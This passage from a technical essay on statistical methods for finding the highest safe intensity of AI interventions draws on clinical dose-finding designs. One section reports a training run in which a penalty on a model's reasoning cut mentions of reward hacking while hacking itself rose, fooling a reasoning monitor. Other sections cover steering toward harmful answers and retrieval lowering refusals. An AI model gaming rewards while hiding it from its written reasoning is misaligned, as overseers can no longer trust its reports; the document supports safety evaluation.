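Theory also predicts peaks. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Let p(z) be the probability of token z without steering. Let M(z) measure how much more likely that token is in text that shows the target trait than in text that does not. In their model, steering with strength α changes the probability to

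p(z) × exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) × exp(α M(z′))

where the sum covers all tokens. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average. Each token therefore peaks and declines once the average overtakes it, apart from those with the very highest M, which keep rising, and those with the very lowest, which only fall.

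An invented example treats three kinds of answer as single tokens:

| Strength | Refusal (M = 0) | Harmful answer (M = 1) | Gibberish (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% |

The probability of the harmful answer peaks at 62% when the strength is about 3.4. The probability of gibberish is almost zero at low strength, but gibberish has the highest M and eventually becomes the most likely output as the strength increases.

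Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. Their theory predicts that the target concept as a whole, meaning all the tokens that express it, becomes steadily more likely and then levels off, so it does not imply that harm itself must peak. Individual tokens peak at different strengths for different prompts, so an average over many prompts will probably show a lower and broader peak than any single prompt would.

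### Choosing which curve to report

The harm rate at a given steering strength depends heavily on the other settings. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues kept the strength at 3 and changed which layers they steered, and the harm rate ranged from 0.3% to 34%. Even two results that appear to use the same strength and layers differ, at 23% and 34%, which is more than chance would normally produce with 313 requests. An evaluator should therefore fix every other setting before raising the strength, and repeat at least one level to see how stable the result is.

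Cao and colleagues also built simpler versions of the steering direction from a limited number of components, and applied them all at the same strength. The harm rate rose from zero with one component to 8.6% with five and 13.4% with ten, then levelled off at about 13% with fifteen.

Researchers sometimes choose their settings by looking at the dose–response curve. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered models' moral judgements and selected the layer by a "dose–response criterion". This suited their purpose of finding out whether a direction influences behaviour at all, but it would be a poor way to test monotonicity. If steering had no effect, five strengths would still produce rates in increasing order once in 120 times by chance. With 80 independent layers to choose from, at least one would show a perfect increase about 49% of the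 time. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real risk is lower, but the selected curve will still look more regular than a typical one.

A maximum is even less informative about how toxicity changes with intensity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering single features of well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. This is good evidence that steering can be dangerous, but an evaluator can't infer from it whether a lower strength would be safe.

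### Retrieval and web access

Giving a model access to outside information tends to make it refuse less. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compares models with no retrieval, agents that can search Wikipedia and agents that can search the web, using five models and four benchmarks, two for bias and two for harmful requests. Refusal rates fell on all four benchmarks with retrieval. On harmful requests, some of these agents refused about as rarely as versions of the models with their safety training removed. Safety instructions raised refusal rates moderately, but in most cases not back to the level without retrieval.

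The paper suggests that instructions such as "search the web" push a model towards completing its task and away from judging whether the task is acceptable. If so, part of the drop comes from the wording of the instructions. An evaluator could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tool by giving a model the same instructions with the tool switched off.

What the agent retrieves also affects whether it refuses a harmful request. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer to such a request begins with a refusal. The table shows this probability without a retrieved page, with a page on a related subject and with an unrelated page.

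| Model | No page | Related page | Unrelated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83% | 18% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92% | 30% | 79% |

The tool call is the same in the last two columns, so most of the drop comes from the content of the page. The size of the drop is not typical, because the researchers tested each model on 50 requests that had already shown the effect. Still, the single intensity level "can read web pages" evidently covers very different risks. An evaluator who tests with random pages could miss most of the danger, since an agent usually looks for pages related to its task.

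Refusal is only a partial measure of harm. A model that refuses less may still give harmless or useless answers, and it can answer a question about social groups without showing bias. More tools don't always increase harm, as Zhong and colleagues' coding experiments showed with an option to flag impossible tasks. The evidence on retrieval supports monotonicity only for tools that bring in outside text, and mainly for the step from no access to some access.

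### Reasoning effort

Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers, so reasoning length is another possible ladder of intensities. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for cases where more reasoning makes performance worse, using five main tasks designed to bring out this effect and 15 safety-related tasks.

For each combination of model and main task, the paper classifies the trend as improving, worsening, flat, noisy or saturated. A trend counts as improving or worsening only if accuracy changes by more than 2% and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Because the researchers built the main tasks to find reversals, the number of reversals doesn't indicate how common they are in ordinary use.

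The rule for calling a trend flat would also be too coarse for strict safety limits. If θ is 0.001, harm could rise by one percentage point, ten times the limit, and the curve would still count as flat.

Evaluators can't use a curve measured across model sizes in place of one measured across reasoning lengths. Some earlier tasks on which larger models do worse showed very little decline with longer reasoning. The paper suggests that increasing model size and lengthening reasoning cause different failures.

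### A falling curve that hid a rise

In all these experiments, the researchers could inspect the final answers. An evaluator who relies on a model's written reasoning to detect harm can misjudge whether harm rises or falls with intensity.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case at Google. During training, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. To estimate the penalty's effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

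During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, these figures imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start:

| Measure | Start of training | End of training | Change |
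|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

Hacking became more common, but a monitor that counted words would show a large improvement, and one that caught every hack the model mentioned would show a small one. The word count fell much more than the number of mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model still referred to its shortcuts but more briefly or in milder terms.

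Google also looked at a comparable run from after it stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The exact percentages may not apply to other models, because the comparison used only one small run with the penalty and one without.

If an evaluator treated the amount of training as the intensity level and monitored only the reasoning, these results would support raising the level further. Google could see the problem because it also had a measure from the solutions that the penalty on the reasoning did not directly suppress.

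### The measured curves compared

The evidence is weakest near a low limit on the rate of harmful answers, where an evaluator needs it most. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 313 requests, the evaluator can conclude only that the true rate is below about 1%. Few measurements cover low intensities, such as between 0% and 10% harmful training data, where the highest safe level probably lies.

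| Intervention | Observed shape | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of harmful training data | rises, then flattens | fairly strong for the rise, since Gulati and Raval and OpenAI's researchers agree; weak for the steep first step |
| More blatant errors in training data | rises, then dips slightly | weak for the dip, which the coherence filter may explain |
| Higher LoRA rank with harmful data | rises, then flattens | moderate; one small model and a severity score |
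| Longer training that rewards wrong answers | rises while answers stay coherent | moderate; one family of models, with later checkpoints excluded |
| Fine-tuning on good data | rises or falls, depending on the test | strong evidence that no single direction holds |
| More general safety data | no steady trend | moderate; four models, one domain |
| Stronger steering towards harm | rises, then falls if incoherent answers count as harmless | strong for the peak in one model; the filter largely determines the fall |
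| Retrieval from Wikipedia or the web | refusal falls | moderate for refusal; weak for harm itself |
| Longer reasoning | varies by task and model | weak for harm, because the main tasks measure performance |
| Longer training with a penalty on written reasoning | mentions of hacking fall while signs of hacking rise | moderate; one small run and one comparison run |

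## What happens if harm does not rise with intensity?

An evaluator who wrongly assumes that harm rises with intensity can approve a dangerous level or stop below a safe one.

### A rising curve that hides a dangerous level

Suppose an evaluator sets the limit θ at 0.10, does 50 runs at each of three levels, and sees one, six and two harmful outcomes, respectively.

| Level | Harmful outcomes in 50 runs | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted rising curve |
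|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The observed rate falls from level 2 to level 3, which monotonicity rules out. The standard repair is isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling curve closest to the data by pooling levels:

1. Move up from the lowest level until one has a lower rate than the level below it.
2. Merge the two and give both their combined rate, meaning all their harmful outcomes divided by all their runs.
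3. If the merged rate is lower than that of the level underneath, merge that level too.
4. Continue to the top.

Here levels 2 and 3 merge, with eight harmful outcomes in 100 runs. Every level then falls within the limit, although level 2's observed harm rate was above it.

Alam and Sultana (2019), in *Isotonic Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, give the result as a formula. If w(r, s) is the combined rate of levels r to s, the estimate for level i is

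min over s ≥ i of [ max over r ≤ i of w(r, s) ]

For level 2, the maximum is 0.12 when s = 2 and 0.08 when s = 3, so the estimate is 0.08.

If harm really does rise with intensity, the dip must be noise and pooling is reasonable. These data can't show whether the dip is noise, because even if levels 2 and 3 had the same harm rate, at least six of the eight harmful outcomes would fall at level 2 about 13% of the time. If the true rates are 0.12 and 0.04, more runs don't correct the error. With equal numbers of runs at both levels, the pooled estimate converges to 0.08.

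An adaptive search can make this underestimate worse, because pooling gives more weight to levels with more runs. Suppose the search does 1,000 runs at level 3, 40 of them harmful, while level 2 still has six harmful runs in 50. The pooled rate is then 4.4%, about a third of the 12% the evaluator observed at level 2.

The distortion can be large. In the steering experiment by Cao and colleagues, isotonic regression would give a harm rate of 17% at strengths 2.5, 3 and 5, although the observed rate at 2.5 was 37%.

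Alam and Sultana tested a dose-finding design based on isotonic estimates in nine simulated scenarios. Toxicity never falls as dose rises in any of them, so the results can't show how the design performs when it does. They do show that the original design can recommend a dose even when every dose is too toxic. When all six doses had toxicities between 0.50 and 0.55 and the target was 0.33, it selected the lowest as the maximum tolerated dose in at least 93% of trials. Alam and Sultana added a stopping rule for such cases.

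### Stopping below a safe level

An evaluator who moves up one level at a time may never reach level 3. If 50 runs at level 2 produce six harmful outcomes, the monotonicity assumption implies that level 3 is also too dangerous, so the evaluator reports level 1. If level 3 has a true harm rate of 4%, the evaluator has wrongly ruled out a useful level.

Approving level 2 is the more dangerous mistake, because it exposes users to more harm than the limit allows. An evaluator can make this mistake without fitting a curve, by assuming that level 2 must be safe because level 3 is. For example, a developer might approve an agent with a full set of tools, then switch one off for a cautious customer. If the agent used that tool to report impossible tasks, the reduced version could be more harmful than the tested one.

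If harm can fall as intensity rises, "the highest safe level" has two meanings. For example, if the true harm rates at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.04, and only level 2 is unsafe, then the highest level that is itself safe is level 3, while the highest safe level with no unsafe level below it is level 1. Level 3 is a valid answer if the developer ships one fixed configuration. If customers can choose a lower setting or stop a fine-tuning run early, the answer has to be level 1.

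### The CRM with the wrong curve

The CRM can tolerate some errors in the shape of its curve. According to *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010), the model only has to fit at and near the MTD. Even a one-parameter curve can match the true toxicity of any single dose with the right parameter value. If a trial settles on one dose, the estimate there can become accurate while the rest of the curve stays wrong. But *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* notes that the wrong model can lead investigators to the wrong dose.

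A hump in the true curve can trap the CRM. A common one-parameter model raises each initial guess to the same power a. Suppose the guesses for the three levels are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the true rates are again 0.02, 0.12 and 0.04, and θ is 0.10. After many runs at one level, the fitted curve matches the true rate there:

| Level with most of the runs | Fitted a | Fitted rates at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Level closest to 0.10 |
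|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.23 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.003, 0.01, 0.04 | 3 |

The search leaves level 1 but can settle at either level 2 or level 3, depending on the early results. If it settles at level 3, the model's estimated harm rate at level 2 is 1% when the true rate is 12%, and more runs at level 3 won't correct the estimate.

### Testing each level in order

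An evaluator can avoid these errors by testing each level separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a general method for choosing a model's settings with a statistical guarantee. One version, fixed-sequence testing, requires the evaluator to choose the order of the levels and an acceptable chance of error δ before seeing any results. The evaluator then does the following:

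1. Take the first level and calculate the chance of seeing so few harmful outcomes if its harm rate were exactly θ.
2. If this chance is at most δ, certify the level and repeat the test at the next one, again with the full δ.
3. Otherwise stop, and certify nothing further.

Usually, someone who tests several levels at 95% confidence has more than a 5% chance of making at least one mistake. Stopping at the first failure prevents this, and the proof is short:

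- Let U be the first level in the order that is really unsafe. If there is none, the evaluator can't certify an unsafe level.
- Any other unsafe level comes after U, so the evaluator can reach it only by certifying U.
- The chance that U passes its test is at most δ.
- The chance of certifying any unsafe level is therefore at most δ.

The proof doesn't need monotonicity because it never compares the harm rates of two levels. Angelopoulos and colleagues write, "Any ordering leads to valid error control".

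With θ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, a level passes after 59 runs without a harmful outcome, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Four levels need 236 such runs. If the evaluator divided the 5% error probability equally among the four tests, each level would need 86 runs without a harmful outcome, or 344 in total.

With the opening data and a limit of 0.10, level 1 passes, because one or fewer harmful outcomes in 50 runs would occur only 3.4% of the time if the true rate were 10%. Level 2 fails, so the evaluator stops. Level 3 would not pass on its own data either, because two or fewer harmful outcomes would occur 11% of the time at that rate.

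The method is more likely to fail to approve a safe level than to approve an unsafe one. If all four levels have a harm rate of 2.5%, half the limit, each has a 22% chance of 59 runs without harm, and all four pass only about once in 400 attempts. Testing each level with 311 runs and allowing up to nine harmful outcomes gives the same confidence, and each of these levels then passes about 75% of the time. All four pass in roughly 31% of attempts, but this requires 1,244 runs in total.

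Angelopoulos and colleagues usually need far less data per setting because they tune thresholds that a user applies to a model's finished output, so one set of outputs provides results for every threshold. When intensity levels differ in tools or fine-tuning dose, each level needs its own runs.

The evaluator can get past a level that is more harmful than those above it by starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ among them. Starting at levels 1 and 3, with 2.5% for each, takes 72 clean runs per level when θ is 0.05. The evaluator can then certify level 3 even if level 2 fails. Because level 3 is run before level 2 is cleared, this approach is better suited to a sandbox than to live users.

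Angelopoulos and colleagues also simulated a V-shaped risk with 5,000 data points and 1,000 settings between 0 and 1. With a risk limit of 0.20, fixed-sequence testing certified settings up to 0.56. Choosing the largest setting whose observed risk was under the limit gave 0.73, but without a guarantee. With a limit of 0.10, fixed-sequence testing certified no settings.

### Deciding after every run

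The tests above assume that the evaluator plans the number of runs in advance. To check the results after every run and certify a level as soon as the evidence is strong enough, the evaluator can use e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a bet. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares them to roulette, where a player who can make money on average has shown that the wheel isn't fair.

The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least θ. In the version that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses for language models, each result multiplies the stake by

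1 + κ(θ − r)

For yes-or-no outcomes, r is 1 after harm and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, κ, can change from run to run but must not depend on the current run's result. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

With θ = 0.05 and a constant κ of 0.5, a clean run multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a harmful one by 0.525. The stake reaches 20, enough for 95% confidence, after 122 clean runs, or after 149 runs if one is harmful. The corresponding fixed plans need only 59 and 93 runs. This method needs more because it allows testing to stop at any time.

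An adaptive form of *Learn then Test* uses e-values to test settings in rounds and drop the unreliable ones early. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends ordinary p-values for a single evaluation whose size is set in advance, and e-values for sequential testing.

Kotte tested thresholds for deciding when a language model should answer and when it should abstain, starting with the strictest. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and target, the betting test certified 80 at strict targets, and a simpler bound certified 51. When Kotte applied certified thresholds to other datasets, on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Dropping the monotonicity assumption therefore doesn't remove the need to test on tasks that resemble real use.

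### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that needs fewer runs but is weaker. Suppose an evaluator tries the same n tasks at every level. The evaluator then chooses the highest level at which

(number of harmful outcomes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ θ

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next task. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of harm on that task is at most θ. With θ = 0.05, 19 tasks without harm are enough, compared with 59 for fixed-sequence testing.

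The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the sets of tasks the evaluator might have drawn. In an individual evaluation, the chosen level's harm rate can be well above the limit. For example, a level with a 10% harm rate has a 14% chance of passing by causing no harm in 19 tasks.

The proof fails if a lower level might be more harmful than a higher one. It starts from an imaginary evaluator who already knows the result of the next task and chooses the highest level at which harm over all n + 1 tasks is at most θ. The next task is statistically no different from the others, so its expected harm at that level is also at most θ. The real evaluator assumes the worst about the next task and so never chooses a higher level than the imaginary evaluator does. The real choice is therefore safe too, provided that a lower level can't be more harmful.

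This step requires monotonicity for every task, not just on average. A task that ends in harm at one level must also end in harm at every higher level, just as a patient with a fixed toxicity threshold is harmed by every dose above it. Random variation between runs can break this condition even when the average harm rate rises with intensity.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an example in which this happens. Suppose the lowest level is harmless, m higher levels all have a harm rate of p, and results at different levels are independent. If q is the chance that one of the higher levels passes by luck, the expected harm is

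p × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

With 50 tasks, p = 0.20 and a limit of 0.10, q is about 1.9%. Ten harmful levels give an expected harm of 3.4%, which is within the limit, but a hundred give 17%. In this example, the average harm rate never falls as intensity rises, so an evaluator who checked only the averages would get no warning.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest counting a task as harmful at a level if it ended in harm there or at any lower level. This simple change restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. If the nine harmful outcomes in the opening example came from nine different tasks out of the same 50, the harm rate at level 3 would become 18%.

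### Three extensions from 2026

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assumes stability instead of monotonicity. A method is stable if removing one task from the data barely changes the risk of the setting it chooses. For smooth losses, the expected harm exceeds the limit by at most L/(m(n + 1)), where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the setting and m is the slope of the risk curve where it crosses the limit. With L = 1, m = 0.5 and 999 tasks, the excess is at most 0.002.

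The bound holds only if the risk curve does not come close to the limit again in a distant region. Otherwise, a single task could move the choice from one side of a hump to the other. Smoothness also has no clear meaning on a ladder of separate tools. For a fixed list of settings, Angelopoulos gives another bound, with an excess that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

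Aldirawi and colleagues also assume a fixed list. They keep the original rule and calculate how far its expected harm can exceed the limit. With m levels and n tasks, the excess is at most

√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

Adding levels raises the maximum excess only slightly because m appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 tasks, the excess is at most 0.013 for four levels and 0.018 for a hundred. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that an excess of about this order is unavoidable for this rule in the worst case. To stay within θ, the evaluator can subtract the maximum excess from θ and aim for that reduced limit, provided the lowest level meets it.

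This correction is too large for strict safety limits. With four levels, the evaluator would need about 1.6 million tasks to shrink it to a limit of 0.001, and more to certify any level, whereas fixed-sequence testing needs 2,995 clean runs per level. The correction is large because the bound does not account for how little a rare outcome varies. Aldirawi and colleagues develop tighter versions that use the observed variation.

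In a test on an object-detection task with 3,000 random splits of the data, the original rule exceeded the target risk in about 48% of splits and the corrected rule in about 1%. The 48% rate doesn't violate the original rule's guarantee, which covers only the average risk, but an evaluator who treats θ as a ceiling could hardly accept exceeding it about half the time.

The third extension changes what the evaluator adjusts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability, that is already safe enough. They then limit how far a new, better-performing policy may depart from it. If π₀ is the safe policy and π₁ the new one, the probability of an action a becomes proportional to

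min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a))

A larger β allows a larger departure from the safe policy, so β acts as an intensity level. Suppose the safe policy takes a reckless action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 20% of the time. Setting β = 5 caps that action at 5%, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The method estimates the harm at each β from past actions, giving more weight to those that the adjusted policy would take more often. The evaluator can therefore assess higher intensities without running them. The method raises β from a very small value and stops before the first value at which a cautious estimate of the harm exceeds the limit. The expected harm can still exceed the limit slightly, by an amount that depends on how much one data point can change β.

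This works only if the evaluator knows the probability of each action and the safe policy can take every action the new one can. A fine-tuned model can meet these conditions because the original model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Adding a new tool breaks them, because an agent without the tool never uses it, so the agent's past actions contain no evidence about the tool's risk.

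Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments:

- **Medical answers.** They removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers and controlled the share of remaining claims that were false. This experiment used a related method that adjusts a threshold, not a policy. It stayed within the target and kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* or the repair that makes losses monotone.
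- **Choosing training data.** On three datasets, the controlled policy kept constraint violations at the 20% target while reducing prediction error. In some cases, it ended with a lower error than the uncontrolled policy.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on molecular design. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80%. Moderate control, with a limit above 60%, slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

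These results show that the method can control a rate, but the limits are much looser than most safety limits, and unusable sequences do not harm anyone. Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to compute.

### Other ways to relax the assumption

Level-set designs sort doses into safe, unsafe and undecided. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* does this with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar doses have similar toxicities but doesn't require toxicity to rise with dose. The basic algorithm scores each dose by how far its range of plausible toxicities extends above or below the limit, whichever is smaller, and next tests the dose with the highest score. With a limit of θ = 0.10, a range of 0.04 to 0.15 extends 0.05 above the limit and 0.06 below it, so it scores 0.05. A range of 0.08 to 0.30 scores only 0.02 because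 it extends just 0.02 below the limit.

The design adds overdose control, because the basic algorithm would test a very dangerous dose if its estimate for that dose was uncertain enough. It still assumes that toxicity rises with dose when it defines the MTD, so that a single boundary separates safe doses from unsafe ones. An evaluator could drop that assumption and report every safe level, but would need a sensible measure of distance between levels. Distance is easy to define for steering strengths but hard to define for tools.

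Partial-order designs handle drug combinations that investigators can't fully rank. *A Simulation Study Evaluating Phase I Clinical Trial Designs for Combinational Agents* (2021) describes a method in which investigators fit a CRM to each ranking they consider possible, then use the ranking with the highest posterior probability to choose the next combination.

An evaluator who suspects a hump could use the same idea on a single ladder by listing 1, 3, 2 as a possible ranking alongside 1, 2, 3. The best-fitting rates under 1, 3, 2 make the opening data about three times as likely as those under 1, 2, 3, which is modest evidence for a hump. The method can only choose among rankings that the evaluator has listed.

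Some designs do not assume that effectiveness or toxicity rises with dose. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents*, score each treatment by a trade-off between the two.

### Comparison with Thompson sampling

The table compares these methods for four levels and a limit of 0.05.

| Method | What it assumes about harm | Runs needed | Harm during the search |
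|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with a rising curve | it rises with intensity and roughly fits the model | no fixed number | depends on the admissible set |
| Fixed-sequence testing | nothing about the shape of the curve | at least 59 per level | at most one harmful outcome, if no level may have any |
| Original conformal risk control | it never falls with intensity on any task | at least 19 tasks, each tried at every level | includes runs at the highest level |
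| Conformal risk control with the correction by Aldirawi and colleagues | the lowest level is well under the limit | more than 640 tasks, each tried at every level | includes runs at the highest level |
| Conformal Policy Control | the starting policy is safe and can take every action | no test runs of the new policy | limited to that of the safe and controlled policies |
| Gaussian-process level sets | it is similar at similar levels | depends on the smoothness of the curve | can be high without overdose control |
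| Partial-order CRM | one of the listed rankings is correct | no fixed number | similar to the CRM |

Fixed-sequence testing produces at most one harmful outcome if the evaluator does the runs one at a time. The first harmful outcome means the current level can't pass, so the search ends. Thompson sampling continues after a harmful outcome.

Thompson sampling can still be the better way to explore, because it doesn't have to certify each lower level before moving on and it can recover from an unlucky result. Its weakness is that its final answer relies on the assumed curve.

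An evaluator could use Thompson sampling to find a promising level, then do 59 new runs there. *Learn then Test* lets an evaluator use one part of the data to choose the order of the tests, as long as the tests themselves use fresh data. If all 59 runs are clean, the evaluator can be 95% confident that this level is safe, whether or not harm rises with intensity. The evaluator has to test lower levels too before approving them.

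### Checking the assumption during the search

An adaptive search produces little evidence about whether harm rises with intensity, because most of its runs are near the limit. The evaluator can correct this by reserving some runs, perhaps one in ten, for levels below the current one. If harm does rise with intensity, these runs are safer than the ones they replace, so the check adds no harm. The evaluator should choose the levels at random and spread the runs over the whole search. Otherwise, a change in the model or the tasks during the search could look like a difference between levels.

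The comparison has to use the observed harm rates, because a curve constrained to rise can never show a fall. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 4% requires about 140 runs at each level. For a fall from 1.2% to 0.4%, it requires about 1,500 runs at each level.

Running the same tasks at both levels can help show whether one is more harmful. Suppose six tasks end in harm at level 2 and two at level 3. If all eight are different tasks and the levels are equally harmful, there is a 14% chance that at least six of the eight harms occur at level 2. If the two tasks that ended in harm at level 3 also did so at level 2, only four tasks had different results, and all four ended in harm only at level 2. The chance of that is 6% if the levels are equally harmful.

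If the check finds that harm clearly falls as intensity rises, the evaluator should stop pooling levels and judge each one by its own results. If it doesn't, harm may still fall between some levels, because a small check can easily miss a peak at an intermediate level. Before approving a lower level, the evaluator should therefore test it directly against θ.

Harm can also peak between two tested levels. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator who tested only strengths 2 and 3 would have missed the peak at 2.5. If users can choose intermediate settings, some of the reserved runs should test them.

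## Is the highest safe level the right target?

The highest safe level is the best choice only if more intensity brings more benefit. If benefit levels off while harm keeps rising, a lower level gives the same benefit with less risk. Oncologists long assumed that a higher dose works better, and many now think this led them to give some drugs at needlessly high doses.

### Why oncologists moved away from the maximum tolerated dose

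The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) that the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) suited chemotherapy because the drugs were not very selective, their effect rose steeply with dose, and patients had no effective alternative and so accepted severe side effects.

Most newer cancer drugs are targeted, meaning they act on a particular molecule the cancer depends on. Once a drug has saturated its target, a larger dose may add only side effects. Doses below the MTD can therefore work about as well, and some trials never reach an MTD. Patients may also take these drugs for years, so even mild diarrhoea can make them give up a drug that works. A phase I trial that counts only severe events over a short period misses this problem.

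FDA announced Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses. FDA's *Project Optimus* page warns that a poorly studied dose can bring "more toxicity without additional efficacy".

The 2024 guidance defines an optimised dosage as one that has the best balance of benefit and risk, or gives the desired effect with the least toxicity. FDA recommends that companies compare several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The trial should be large enough to assess each dose's safety and activity, but it does not have to prove that one dose is better. Investigators may close a dose group partway through. The guidance is not binding. According to FDA's *Statistical Designs and Considerations for Dose Optimization with Drug Combination*, a research project that began in September 2025, the best way to run such comparisons is still unknown.

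### Sotorasib

The lung cancer drug sotorasib shows how hard it is to establish that a drug's benefit has levelled off. FDA approved it in 2021 at 960 mg a day. According to Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, an opinion article, doses above 240 mg do not raise the drug's concentration in the blood because the body's absorption is saturated. FDA therefore required a trial of the two doses. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* gives the results for 209 patients:

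| | 240 mg | 960 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| Overall survival | 11.7 months | 13 months |
| Severe side effects | 19.3% | 35.6% |
| Stopped treatment | 9.6% | 12.5% |

That review calls the response rate at 960 mg superior, but Strohbehn and colleagues write that the higher dose failed to show superiority on FDA's chosen measure. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference in response runs from roughly 4 points favouring the lower dose to 20 points favouring the higher one. The trial therefore can't show whether the extra 720 mg helps. The difference in severe side effects is much harder to attribute to chance. FDA and Amgen, the manufacturer, kept the dose at 960 mg.

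Strohbehn and colleagues doubt that companies have changed their habits since. Divarasib, a newer drug for the same target, shrank tumours at doses from 50 to 400 mg, and its developers took 400 mg into later trials. That may be the best dose, but the published data do not show that a lower one would be worse.

### Thompson sampling with two outcomes

Strohbehn and colleagues describe the goal as the minimum dose that achieves maximal efficacy. Aziz and colleagues give Thompson sampling the same goal, with a toxicity limit added:

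best dose = the smallest k whose efficacy equals the highest efficacy among doses with p_k ≤ θ

They call it the minimal effective dose, but in phase II trials that term usually means the smallest dose that reaches a chosen level of efficacy, which can be a different dose.

Investigators now record two yes-or-no results per patient, one for toxicity and one for efficacy, and the model treats them as independent. Toxicity follows the same rising logistic curve as in the toxicity-only algorithm. Efficacy follows a second logistic curve that stops rising at an unknown dose τ:

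eff_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ₀ − γ₁v_m)), where m is the smaller of k and τ

The numbers v_k come from physicians' guesses about efficacy, just as the effective doses u_k come from their guesses about toxicity. The prior for τ can give every dose equal weight.

For each cohort, the investigator does the following:

1. Draw a toxicity curve from the posterior and find the highest dose on it with a toxicity of at most θ.
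2. Draw an efficacy curve, including a value of τ.
3. Give whichever is lower, the dose from step 1 or dose τ.

Suppose the toxicities drawn are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.38, and θ is 0.35. The highest safe dose is dose 5. If the drawn τ is 3, the patient receives dose 3, because doses 4 and 5 would add toxicity without adding efficacy. If τ is 6, the patient receives dose 5.

TS_A again draws only from an admissible set, here doses whose toxicity has at most a 90% probability of exceeding θ. A dose that more than three patients have taken must also have at least a 40% probability of working in over 20% of patients. If no dose qualifies, the trial stops.

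### What the simulations found

Aziz and colleagues compared TS_A with MTA-RA, an earlier design for targeted drugs that randomly draws only τ, from values almost as probable as the most probable one. They simulated 2,000 trials in each of 13 scenarios, with six doses, 60 patients and θ = 0.35. The table shows six of these scenarios, and "Too toxic" is the percentage of trials in which the design recommended a dose with toxicity above θ.

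| Scenario: toxicity; efficacy | Best dose | Highest safe dose | Best dose named, MTA-RA / TS_A (%) | Too toxic, MTA-RA / TS_A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60; 0.10, 0.35, then 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 54.9 / 59.4 | 8.2 / 3.7 |
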